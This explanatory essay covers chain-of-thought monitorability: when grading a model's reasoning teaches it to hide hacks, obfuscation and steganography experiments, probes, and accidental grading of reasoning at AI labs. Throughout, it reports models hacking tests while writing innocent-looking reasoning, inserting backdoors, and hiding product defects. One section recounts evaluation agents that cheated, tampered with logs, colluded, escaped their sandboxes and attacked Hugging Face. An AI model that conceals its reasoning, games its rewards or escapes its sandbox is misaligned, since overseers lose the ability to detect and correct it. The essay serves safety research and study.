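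## When does grading reasoning teach a model to hide it?

Grading the steps of a model's reasoning made its mathematics sounder, while penalising suspicious reasoning taught OpenAI's models to keep cheating without mentioning it. Both methods put optimization pressure on reasoning, so that pressure alone can't explain the different results. In 2026 Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed that the result depends on how compatible the reward for the reasoning is with the reward for the final output.

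### Words and computation

Kaufmann and colleagues split the total reward into two parts:

R = R_output(final output) + R_text(chain of thought).

The output reward might depend on whether code passes its tests, and the text reward might be a monitor's penalty. The text reward favours certain words regardless of what the model does afterwards, while the output reward favours whatever computation leads to a high-scoring output. When the model relies on its written reasoning to produce the output, it does much of that computation in the text, so both rewards shape the same passage.

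The framework assumes that models start out transparent, meaning that they reason in human language and, on hard problems, tend to write out all the critical steps. Kaufmann and colleagues then ask which rewards would push a model away from reasoning this way. They study this with a coding model that can pass its tests by cheating.

The reward for a model's reasoning text conflicts with the reward for its output if text that scores well can't describe the computation that produces high-scoring output. This happens when a monitor penalises any mention of cheating but the model has to cheat to pass the tests. The model can then earn both rewards only by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

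The rewards are orthogonal if some text earns the maximum text reward and still describes the computation accurately. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a reward for reasoning only in capital letters. The model can still write in capitals that it is going to cheat, and a monitor can read this as easily as before. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language looks orthogonal too.

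The rewards are aligned if earning a high text reward forces the model to do computation that also improves the output. A grader might reward the coding model for working out what its program should do with unusual inputs. If the tests are thorough, that work helps the program pass them.

These categories describe a pair of rewards, so a grader can't be classified on its own. If the developer replaced the thorough tests with ones that are easy to cheat, the model could write the same careful analysis and then submit a solution that cheats. The two rewards would no longer be aligned, and they would be in conflict if the grader also penalized any mention of the cheat.

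### Backdoors and coin flips

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks. In one, a model inserted a backdoor (a deliberately hidden flaw) into code while a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, a model tracked a coin through a series of flips and reported which side ended up showing, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The researchers classified each pair of rewards in advance, then used either ordinary reinforcement learning or an in-context version, in which a model learns from earlier attempts and rewards shown in its prompt.

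Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, which made the model abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer tell what it was reasoning about. A developer might add such a penalty just to save computing power, so rewards can conflict even when the model is doing nothing wrong and nobody is trying to censor its reasoning.

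Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn from than the other kinds. Kaufmann and colleagues think this explains why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though they put pressure on reasoning. Conflicting rewards encourage a model to hide its reasoning, but the model still has to learn how to do so effectively.

### When concealment pays

A calculation shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing. Its honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and a hack always passes if the model works it out in its reasoning. A monitor subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions the hack. If the model leaves the hack out of its reasoning, the hack goes undetected and passes with probability q.

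| Strategy | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open hacking | 1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Unmentioned hacking | q | q |

Without the penalty, open hacking earns the most reward, so the model has no reason to hide anything. The penalty makes honest work earn more than open hacking, as the developer intended, but hacking without mentioning it earns more than honest work whenever q is greater than 0.4.

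If q is 0.9, a larger penalty won't help, because the model never incurs it. A smaller penalty may not help either. With a penalty of 0.2, open hacking would earn 0.8, still less than the 0.9 from hiding the hack. The developer should instead fix the tests or make honest work earn more. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, hiding a hack with a q of 0.9 would no longer be worthwhile.

Hiding a hack is also less rewarding if the monitor sometimes detects it. If the monitor flags an unmentioned hack with probability d, the model earns q − 0.8d on average. With q at 0.9, honest work earns more once d exceeds 0.625. False alarms have the opposite effect because they lower the average reward for honest work. If the monitor flagged one honest attempt in ten, honest work would earn only 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32.

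The value of q depends on how much the hack needs written reasoning. A model can return a memorised answer to a known test without writing anything about it, so q may be close to 1. A hack with many dependent steps is more likely to need load-bearing reasoning, which makes it harder to carry out silently. Suppose the model completes each step without writing it down 90% of the time, and the hack needs n such steps. If the steps succeed or fail independently, then

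q = 0.9ⁿ.

With three steps, q is 0.73, and hiding the hack has a higher expected reward than honest work. With nine, q falls to 0.39 and honest work does slightly better. The same penalty could therefore teach a model to hide a simple hack but give up a complicated one.

The calculation shows which strategy training favours, but not whether the model will discover it. Training can reward silent hacking only if the model tries it, and a model that tries it early may settle into it before learning to do the task well.

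### Concealment in open models

OpenAI ran its March 2025 experiments on its own models and training systems, so outsiders couldn't check them. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026) reproduced the effect on open models in two environments. The first used basic Python problems that the model could solve honestly. In the second, called Largest Island, only hacking earned any reward, so in the example above, concealment would be worth more than honest work for any q greater than 0. In both environments, models trained on task and monitor rewards together learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to hack.

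Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. They gave it two tests for each problem and withheld a third to detect programs written only to pass those two. They first trained the model briefly on examples of hacked code, so that it would try both hacking the tests and solving the problems. With a monitor's penalty in place, the model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and returned to hacking. A developer who looked only at the early results would have concluded that the penalty worked.

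Concealment can become almost complete. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a model trained in the same way hacked in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. The model was small and the monitor was weak, so we can infer little from these figures about how common concealment would be in a leading developer's training.

When the text no longer gives a hack away, the network's internal activity still may. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from that activity. Probes that read the activity during the reasoning still caught a high share of these hacks. The paper also found that hacking weakened the relationship between the activity during the reasoning and the activity during the answer. A developer could use a probe as a second monitor,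 provided it doesn't also flag a lot of honest work.

Those probes observed the model without affecting its reward. Training against a probe brings back the risk that the model learns to hide its reasoning. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) trained models against such probes in a coding environment where hacking arose naturally. Some models learned to justify a hack in text that didn't trigger the probe. Even without a penalty, the models' internal activity changed enough during training to make the probes less effective. But combining a strong penalty with a strict limit on how far the model could move from its original behaviour sometimes produced honest models.

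Probes can also fail because of a measurement mistake rather than concealment. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* describes a probe that distinguished hacks from honest code moderately well before training. During training, the software read the probe at a different point in the text, where its score was almost zero from the start. All three models ended up hacking in more than 95% of their attempts, but a developer watching the score would have seen the same low number that concealment can produce.

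### Attempts that failed to produce concealment

Anthropic tried to train one of its own models to hide reasoning that it needed. In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to solve programming-contest problems and insert a working backdoor into each solution. Reasoning helps with both tasks, and because both involve code, harmful reasoning is harder to tell apart from harmless reasoning.

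The researchers first trained the model on reasoning they had rewritten to look innocent, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for evading monitors. These monitors ran on an older model and flagged only 1% of honest solutions. The researchers measured how often a backdoor both worked and escaped detection, counting only correct solutions. They also measured whether this rate rose when the model could reason for longer.

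Anthropic trained three versions of the model:

- Against a monitor that saw only the code, longer reasoning produced more successful backdoors. The model discussed them extensively in its reasoning.
- Against a monitor that also read the reasoning, the model learned to persuade the monitor that obvious backdoors were harmless. A monitor that saw only the code still caught them.
- Against both monitors together, with either able to raise the alarm, longer reasoning gave no benefit. The model's success rate changed little over the course of training.

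In the second version, q stayed high because the model could write down everything it needed, as long as it persuaded the monitor with an innocent explanation. Persuasion couldn't work in the third version, because the monitor never read the reasoning. The model would instead have had to reason in a way that was both useful and inconspicuous, and it didn't learn to.

This is good evidence that one model in 2025 had difficulty hiding reasoning it needed to do its task, but much weaker evidence that grading reasoning is safe. Anthropic used several orders of magnitude less computing power than a production training run and said that its results did not count against keeping monitors out of training. A commenter also pointed out that the monitor's prompt contained much of the instruction that had told the model to insert a backdoor. An ordinary monitor wouldn't know so precisely what to look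 for.

Other experiments also suggest that reasoning is harder to hide when the model needs it. METR (2025) describes a test in which Emmons and colleagues told two Gemini models to solve difficult science questions while making their reasoning appear to be about a different science. Both models struggled to evade the monitor. Emmons and colleagues also trained a model against a reasoning monitor. The model learned to leave out particular intermediate results in a mathematics problem, and according to Anthropic its performance suffered, as a falling q would predict.

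Haskins, Chughtai and Engels compared models that had learned about monitoring with models that hadn't, on a task that involved stealing login credentials. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, knowledge of monitoring reduced detection by 7.4% on the turns when the model was carrying out the theft. It reduced detection by 22.5% on other turns, because the model stopped mentioning the theft when it didn't need to. A monitor would therefore lose some early warnings but could still catch most of the thefts it caught before. Across eight models, those with greater controllability were also better at hiding their reasoning.

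A model may also keep all the necessary steps but change how it writes them. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, penalised words that a small model normally used to work through a problem. In a coin-flip task, the model learned in some runs to replace the words for the two sides with arbitrary symbols, and it answered 98% of questions correctly. When they forced the same symbol into the start of every trace, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, which shows that the model was using the symbols to work out its answers.

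In this experiment the reasoning was load-bearing and q was still almost 1. The monitor checked only for listed words, and the coin task needed only two substitute symbols. A monitor that could interpret the text might have decoded the symbols, and a complicated plan would need many more. So a developer can't assume that load-bearing reasoning will stay readable. Whether it does depends on how well the monitor can interpret the text and how easily the model can change its wording.

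### Why step grading worked in mathematics

In the mathematics experiments, the steps that earned good grades also led to right answers, so the model had nothing to gain from hiding its method.

The subject of a problem does not by itself keep a model from learning to hide its reasoning. In the experiment by Anwar and colleagues where the scorer accepted any negative number, the two rewards conflicted because a model that admitted to using this flaw would have lost its text reward. Honest work probably earned little reward, since the researchers kept only problems that another model solved at most 10% of the time. A concealed hack needed almost no reasoning, and q was high.

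Step grading can fail even when rewards don't conflict. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on process scores alone, and the models learned to exploit the grader's mistakes by writing empty or faulty mathematics. There was no output reward to conflict with the process scores, and the models had no second activity to conceal. A developer therefore needs both a grader that is hard to fool and an output reward that favours the same reasoning as the grader.

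The framework also implies that some rewards on reasoning could make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues tested a reward that is higher when the model's own reasoning makes its output easier to predict:

log(probability of the output given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of the output given the reasoning from every attempt at the same prompt).

Suppose a program has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that led to it, and an average probability of 0.2 given the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts. The reward is log 4, or about 1.4 before scaling. If the model writes the same innocent text in every attempt, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is 0. Innocent-looking reasoning followed by an unrelated hack therefore gets little reward.

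With this reward added, the model trained against a monitor on Python problems gradually stopped hacking, and the mathematics model never started. On a third task, translating theorems into a formal language, hacking became less common but didn't disappear. The reward can also help after a model has learned to hack. In the later paper, Anwar and colleagues applied a version of it to the model that had hacked in 86.3% of its attempts. Hacking fell to 26.6%, correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the share of hacks the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

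That monitor still missed most of the hacks. A model could also earn this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning or by developing a private code. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b how the reward worked, it copied its answer more often, although it rarely tried to exploit the reward. These results weaken the claim that any pressure on a model's reasoning teaches the model to hide it, but they come from short training runs, and a more capable model might be more likely to take these shortcuts.

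### Can a developer recognise a conflict in advance?

Kaufmann and colleagues intend developers to classify rewards before training. The researchers could do this in their own experiments because they had designed the tasks and knew which computation would earn the output reward. A developer worried about reward hacking usually lacks that knowledge. A penalty for suspicious reasoning conflicts with the output reward when a hack would increase that reward, and a developer who knew what the hack was could fix the tests instead.

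The definition of conflict suggests a partial check. The developer could write a trace that openly describes a known hack and see how the grader scores it. If the grader marks it down and the hack earns a high output reward, the rewards conflict. A good score doesn't rule out a conflict, because the grader might still mark down traces that describe hacks nobody has thought of.

Some conflicts are matters of degree, with no clear point at which they begin. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty that favored shorter reasoning only when the answer was correct. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and readable it was. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. On a broader set of exam questions, it fell only from 3.958 to 3.872.

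Identical rewards can also lead to different behaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* penalised a model for settling on its final answer too early in its reasoning, because the usual hack was available from the start. The researchers ran one version of the penalty three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. By the end, the models hacked in 9%, 13% and 93% of attempts, although the median penalty score was zero in all three runs. Some models had learned to fill the start of the trace with general planning and submit the hack anyway.

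That penalty may not have conflicted with the output reward. A model could write some filler and then describe the hack openly, which would make the two rewards orthogonal by definition. The penalty still didn't control the behaviour, and its score didn't reveal the failure. If two rewards don't conflict, a developer can conclude that the model has no need to hide its reasoning, but not that the reward will stop the hack.

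The assumption of initial transparency can also be wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the model hid its use of nationality even when an accidental reward favoured openness, apparently out of a habit it had before training. The framework doesn't account for such habits or for reasoning that nobody grades. Yet in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a monitor flagged only 18% of hacks by a model trained on flawed output rewards alone.

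A developer may also misjudge which rewards it is applying, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues. Concealment learned from one conflict can also spread, since Skaf and colleagues found in another of their tasks that a model trained to avoid certain names also encoded names that training had never penalised. A developer who checks the rewards for one task may therefore learn little about how a model will reason after training on many.

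A developer can be most confident that there is no conflict when it can check answers reliably and sound reasoning is the only practical way to get them right, as in much of school mathematics. For other tasks, it needs evidence about the model's behaviour that doesn't come from the reward or the monitor. In the coding experiments, this evidence came from tests the model never saw, which showed whether its programs worked regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. Many of the tasks for which Ought proposed process supervision have no such tests.

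## Why leave reasoning ungraded, and do developers manage to?

If a developer can't tell whether a reward for reasoning will conflict with the reward for results, they can avoid the question by not grading the reasoning. People and monitors would still read it, but nothing they found would change the reward.

### From thinking out loud to reasoning models

In 2022, before reasoning models existed, the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed making language models write out their reasoning and using it to oversee them, an approach she called externalized reasoning oversight. It required tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, models that could pass those tests, and a way to act on what was found in the reasoning.

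Lanham sketched two ways to make a model depend more on its written reasoning. Developers could give the model fewer layers, so that it could do less computation before it had to write something down. They could also train a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal activity while the model was still reasoning, and penalise the model when the guess was right. The penalty would discourage the model from settling on an answer before it had finished writing.

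Lanham also considered two ways to act on bad reasoning. An automated tool could read the reasoning before the model acted, block the action and raise an alarm, or developers could train the model on people's approval of its reasoning. She warned that this training might push the model to obfuscate its reasoning or hide messages in it, which is roughly what OpenAI observed three years later.

Ought saw the proposal as similar to its own bet on supervising process. The main difference was that Ought wanted to avoid training the chain of reasoning end to end, and planned to divide it into steps that didn't share the larger context.

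Reasoning models gave the idea a stronger basis, because developers reward their answers and not their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages the model from putting in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a monitor to find such things. The first is that models have to reason in writing to do hard enough tasks, and they tend to use words in their ordinary meanings because they first learn from human text. For example, a model would probably have to write out its planning in order to copy itself to another computer unnoticed. But Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning. An agent that already controls a company's payments might do great damage with one simple action.

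The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk later that year, Korbak (2025) added that models struggle to leave information out even when told to.

Grading the reasoning puts this habit at risk first, because a model that mentions a simple hack only out of habit can carry out the hack just as well without mentioning it.

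### Keeping the monitor independent

Another reason to keep a monitor's verdicts out of training is that the developer needs them to check whether training worked. Once each flag reduces the reward, a drop in flags may mean that the model has stopped reward hacking, or only that it has stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, as happened in OpenAI's March 2025 experiments.

If the developer instead repairs the tests and leaves the reasoning ungraded, a fall in flags is better evidence that the hacking has stopped, because training has not rewarded the model for leaving hacks out of its reasoning. It still isn't proof, since the model's habits might have changed for another reason.

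Even fixing training tasks puts some pressure on reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find hacks and then fix the tasks, they may, over several training runs, favour models that don't mention their hacks, because only the hacks that models mention get fixed.

This pressure is probably much weaker than a penalty in the reward. Suppose a developer trains eight versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags. That choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, whereas a penalty can adjust the model after each of millions of attempts. Developers can therefore act on a monitor's flags without losing all of its value as a check, if they do so rarely and keep the flags out of the reward.

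Human raters can also unintentionally put pressure on the reasoning. If they see it while comparing answers, they may prefer answers that follow pleasant reasoning. A reward model trained on their choices can then pass on that preference, even if it sees only answers.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Korbak and colleagues listed several uses for readable reasoning besides catching misconduct as it happens. It can reveal a model's goals before the model does anything wrong, and it can show that an evaluation is flawed, for instance because the model recognises it as a test. An attack in July 2026 gave investigators a chance to use such reasoning on a large scale.

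During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, some of the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned over six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

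Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, supposed to be working in separate sandboxes, helped one another through an unsanctioned message board. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 of the agents took part.

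Much of this account could have come from the agents' messages to one another, but their reasoning traces helped show why individual agents behaved as they did. The report by METR (2026) and Redwood Research quotes the reasoning of three agents to show how an agent typically came across the board and joined the attack. Another agent worked out that a fellow agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this wrong, and decided to take no part. From a record of actions alone, a reader might not be able to tell that agent from one that never understood what was going on.

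The traces did not stop the attack, however. It began in an evaluation, and OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring elsewhere, on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the highest risks.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing the system on an attack it already understood. The system also combines probes of internal activity with models that review both reasoning and tool use, so the replay doesn't show how much reviewing the reasoning contributed to the alert.

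A separate incident in September was a fairer test because it was new. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Here too, the model's actions may have been enough for the system to detect the exploit.

### What the rule costs

If a monitor catches a model planning a hack, a developer who follows the rule can't penalise the plan. The developer can still fix the test, or penalise the hack itself if it appears in the code. Neither option helps when only the reasoning is bad. For example, a model might give a customer sound advice while reasoning that it wants her to depend on it. The advice deserves a high reward, so the developer has to leave the reasoning as it is or try to change the underlying aim through some other kind of training.

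Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, "though far from clear", that some kinds of process supervision could make models much safer by correcting their reasoning. Process supervision might also help with tasks whose results are hard to judge, which was Ought's original purpose for it. Korbak and colleagues therefore did not ask for an unconditional ban on process supervision. If it greatly improved a model's alignment and only slightly reduced its monitorability, a developer might reasonably accept the loss.

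They wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and take them into account in training and deployment. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave similar advice. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends treating monitorability as a key metric in development and deployment decisions.

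Weighing alignment against monitorability is difficult because developers judge a model's alignment partly by reading its reasoning. If they have trained that reasoning to look better, some of the apparent improvement in alignment may be a loss of monitorability.

Raw reasoning may also be unfit to show to customers. It can contain offensive language or a false accusation that the model later drops, and training hasn't taught the model to keep such things out. Showing it would let users notice and report problems. But Korbak and colleagues feared that the legal and reputational risks would push developers to train the reasoning to look safe, and they made no recommendation on whether to show it. DeepSeek did train R1 with a safety grader that scored its reasoning along with its answers.

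A developer could instead show users a summary written by another model and keep the original reasoning for its monitors. Users then could not check the reasoning themselves, and outside researchers would depend on the developer for access, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

Some harms never appear in the reasoning. One early critic of Lanham's proposal observed that most of the species people have driven to extinction died out as an unintended side effect of changes to the environment. An AI system carrying out a huge project might likewise never think about the people it was going to hurt. Its reasoning would contain no bad intention to detect, so the monitor would have to foresee the harm itself. Lanham replied that her proposal was aimed at reasoning people would disapprove of and wasn't meant to prevent every kind of failure.

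This objection applies to reading reasoning whether or not anyone grades it, but grading may have an advantage here. A developer could reward reasoning that considers who might be harmed, at least for the kinds of harm the developer had thought of.

### Training reasoning to be informative

Some researchers doubt that leaving reasoning ungraded will be enough to keep it readable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a developer would need to base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on monitoring a model's reasoning. The developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning. It would also need to keep that reasoning monitorable, which might mean intervening in training or building another model to translate it into readable text.

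In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues propose a separate training stage for this purpose. It uses the reward described earlier, which is higher when a model's reasoning makes its output easier to predict, but drops the rewards for completing tasks and satisfying a monitor. They also make two changes to stop the model from earning the reward in unhelpful ways.

One change concentrates training on the least informative traces. If the model writes 16 traces for a prompt, the four most informative all count as equally good, so the model gains only by improving the other 12.

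The other change penalises the model if the same reasoning starts leading to different outputs than before. Without this penalty, the model could invent a private code in which "check the edge cases" meant "submit the hack". Such a code would let the model predict the output easily but would mislead anyone else.

The effect of this penalty shows up in the coding model that had learned to conceal its hacks:

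| | Before | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hack | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that solve the problem | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Hacks the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Honest attempts it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Without the penalty, the model hacked less often and the monitor caught more of the remaining hacks. But in about two thirds of its attempts, the model neither hacked nor solved the problem, and the monitor wrongly flagged one in five of its honest attempts. The penalty made the model much more useful but reduced detection somewhat.

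Another test used a customer-support model that had learned to conceal defects without any reward on its reasoning, so a rule against grading reasoning would not have prevented the concealment. Following a method from Haskins and colleagues, the researchers had trained gpt-oss-120b on invented documents that taught it to hide defects in products and described a monitor that was reading its reasoning and might have it shut down. Before the new training, the model denied defects in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterward, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

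The method also partly repaired reasoning that a length penalty had made too brief. On difficult science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the lost completeness and readability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

Models with undamaged reasoning improved too. On one set of harmful requests, a small monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) rose from 61.3% to 66.1%. The model behaved unsafely about as often as before, so the monitor's improvement there did not simply come from the model behaving better.

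There is less evidence that the answers came to depend more on the written reasoning. In the model trained to be brief, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, which is within the margin of error.

A ban on optimization pressure, read literally, would rule this method out, because it rewards some reasoning texts more than others. But the method avoids the main danger behind the ban because no monitor's verdict enters the reward, so a monitor can still check the result independently. The only check the developer loses is the measure of informativeness used in the reward. Anwar and colleagues present the method as an addition to the practice of shielding reasoning from direct pressure, not as a reason to abandon that practice.

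It is too early for developers to rely on the method. The tests of recovery used models the researchers had damaged on purpose, and nobody has shown that the gains survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor. The method also rewards only reasoning that helps predict the output. Suppose a model writes that it would like more influence, decides that seeking it now would be too risky, and answers honestly. If its answer would have been the same anyway, it gets no extra reward for mentioning the wish.

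### Graders that saw reasoning by accident

A developer committed to leaving reasoning ungraded can still grade it by accident, because training systems are large and complicated. Many reinforcement learning tasks use a language model to score a transcript of what the model being trained did. If someone sets up the transcript to include the chain of thought, the reasoning can influence the reward without anyone having decided that it should.

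Graders have seen models' reasoning during training at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning, scanned its earlier runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which puts the affected share at 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review also reports that graders saw the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

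These percentages measure how often a grader could have reacted to the reasoning, not how often one did. A grader told to check whether some code works might ignore the reasoning completely, so Anthropic's larger share doesn't necessarily mean that its models were affected more.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have made its models much harder to monitor. It found no easily measured difference between the rewards given by graders that saw the reasoning and those given by graders that didn't. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and found no effect on its score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

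Redwood Research mostly agreed. It estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern was about changes too rare for either test to detect.

### Why an unchanged average isn't enough

Redwood Research gave a hypothetical example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories the grader saw, the model mentioned that it had a misaligned aim of gaining power, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. As a share of all trajectories, that is

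1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. The review gives the product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large. In a run of ten million trajectories, the grader would have seen the reasoning in 150,000 and penalised it in 150. The model might then learn not to mention the aim, and its reasoning might not change in any other way.

OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss this. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If the difference in instructions alone caused disagreement in, say, 3% of cases, the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the grade in another 1%, let alone 0.1%.

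The monitorability score would probably miss it as well. Imagine a test of 10,000 traces in which a monitor is right 80% of the time. Chance alone typically moves that figure by about

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000) = 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points. If one trace in 1,000 used to mention a worrying aim and all ten mentions disappeared, the monitor's accuracy could fall by 0.1 points at most. In practice it might not fall at all, because the evaluations behind OpenAI's score look for the influence of particular hints, for particular solutions and for particular kinds of cheating. They wouldn't record the loss of a remark that none of them asks about.

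Whether 150 penalties could teach a model to hide its reasoning depends on how much training that takes. Redwood Research argued that OpenAI's runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one might exceed the training in almost all published experiments on the question. It guessed that the run used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning had changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected trajectories, those trajectories would contain up to 1.5 billion tokens. At the hypothetical example's rate of 0.1%, they would contain up to 150 million, so correcting the arithmetic slip weakens the argument somewhat. Outsiders can't do the calculation properly because OpenAI treats the true size of its training runs as commercially sensitive.

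OpenAI's best answer came from experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to that pressure than the accident had for any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured changed little. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But a habit of occasionally mentioning a bad aim might respond at a different rate, so Redwood Research wanted OpenAI to test that directly.

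OpenAI may already have the information to rule out the example. If its staff or monitors read enough of the traces during training, they would have noticed a model that mentioned a desire for power once in every thousand attempts. Redwood Research made this point itself, and estimated a chance of about 3% that the accident had suppressed mentions of misaligned aims or other concerning things. It added that if the model tried to do something harmful, the traces would probably still reveal it. Developers might have lost early evidence of the model's aims, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem.

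The review also shows that much of the reassurance depends on trusting OpenAI. The company shared a draft, answered Redwood Research's most important questions and added the answers to its published account, but Redwood said the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Redwood Research warned against focusing too much on this one kind of mistake. Models can also pick up unreadable reasoning by imitating earlier models, and rewards for outputs can affect reasoning that no grader sees. Redwood was more worried that companies had made such an error across several frontier models before noticing. As AI systems take over more of developers' work, they may miss similar errors or even introduce them deliberately.

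### OpenAI's stated policy

OpenAI has since stated, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. This follows the advice from Korbak and colleagues, but the post describes the process only in general terms and doesn't commit OpenAI to a minimum score.

OpenAI had set out a more specific rule on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should instead adjust graders to penalise attempts to hack the training environment, and use a live monitoring system to catch misaligned actions. The rule is one of several guidelines in the document, which calls for structured safety documentation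 before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them. Keeping reasoning from graders would prevent a repeat of the accident if OpenAI's detection system finds every grader that can see it. Hiding the reasoning would not by itself rule out a length penalty, since a program can count tokens without reading them.

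## Does ungraded reasoning stay truthful?

Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded removes one incentive to hide things there, but it doesn't give the model a reason to write down everything that influences its answer. Experiments since 2025 have shown that models often leave influences out.

### Hints that models used without mentioning

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked reasoning models test questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Typical hints in such experiments are a professor's opinion or metadata that contains the answer.

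*Reasoning for No Reason* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Both did better than ordinary chat models from the same companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. For hints that suggested misconduct, such as a message telling the model it had unauthorised access, The Decoder gives rates of 20 to 29%.

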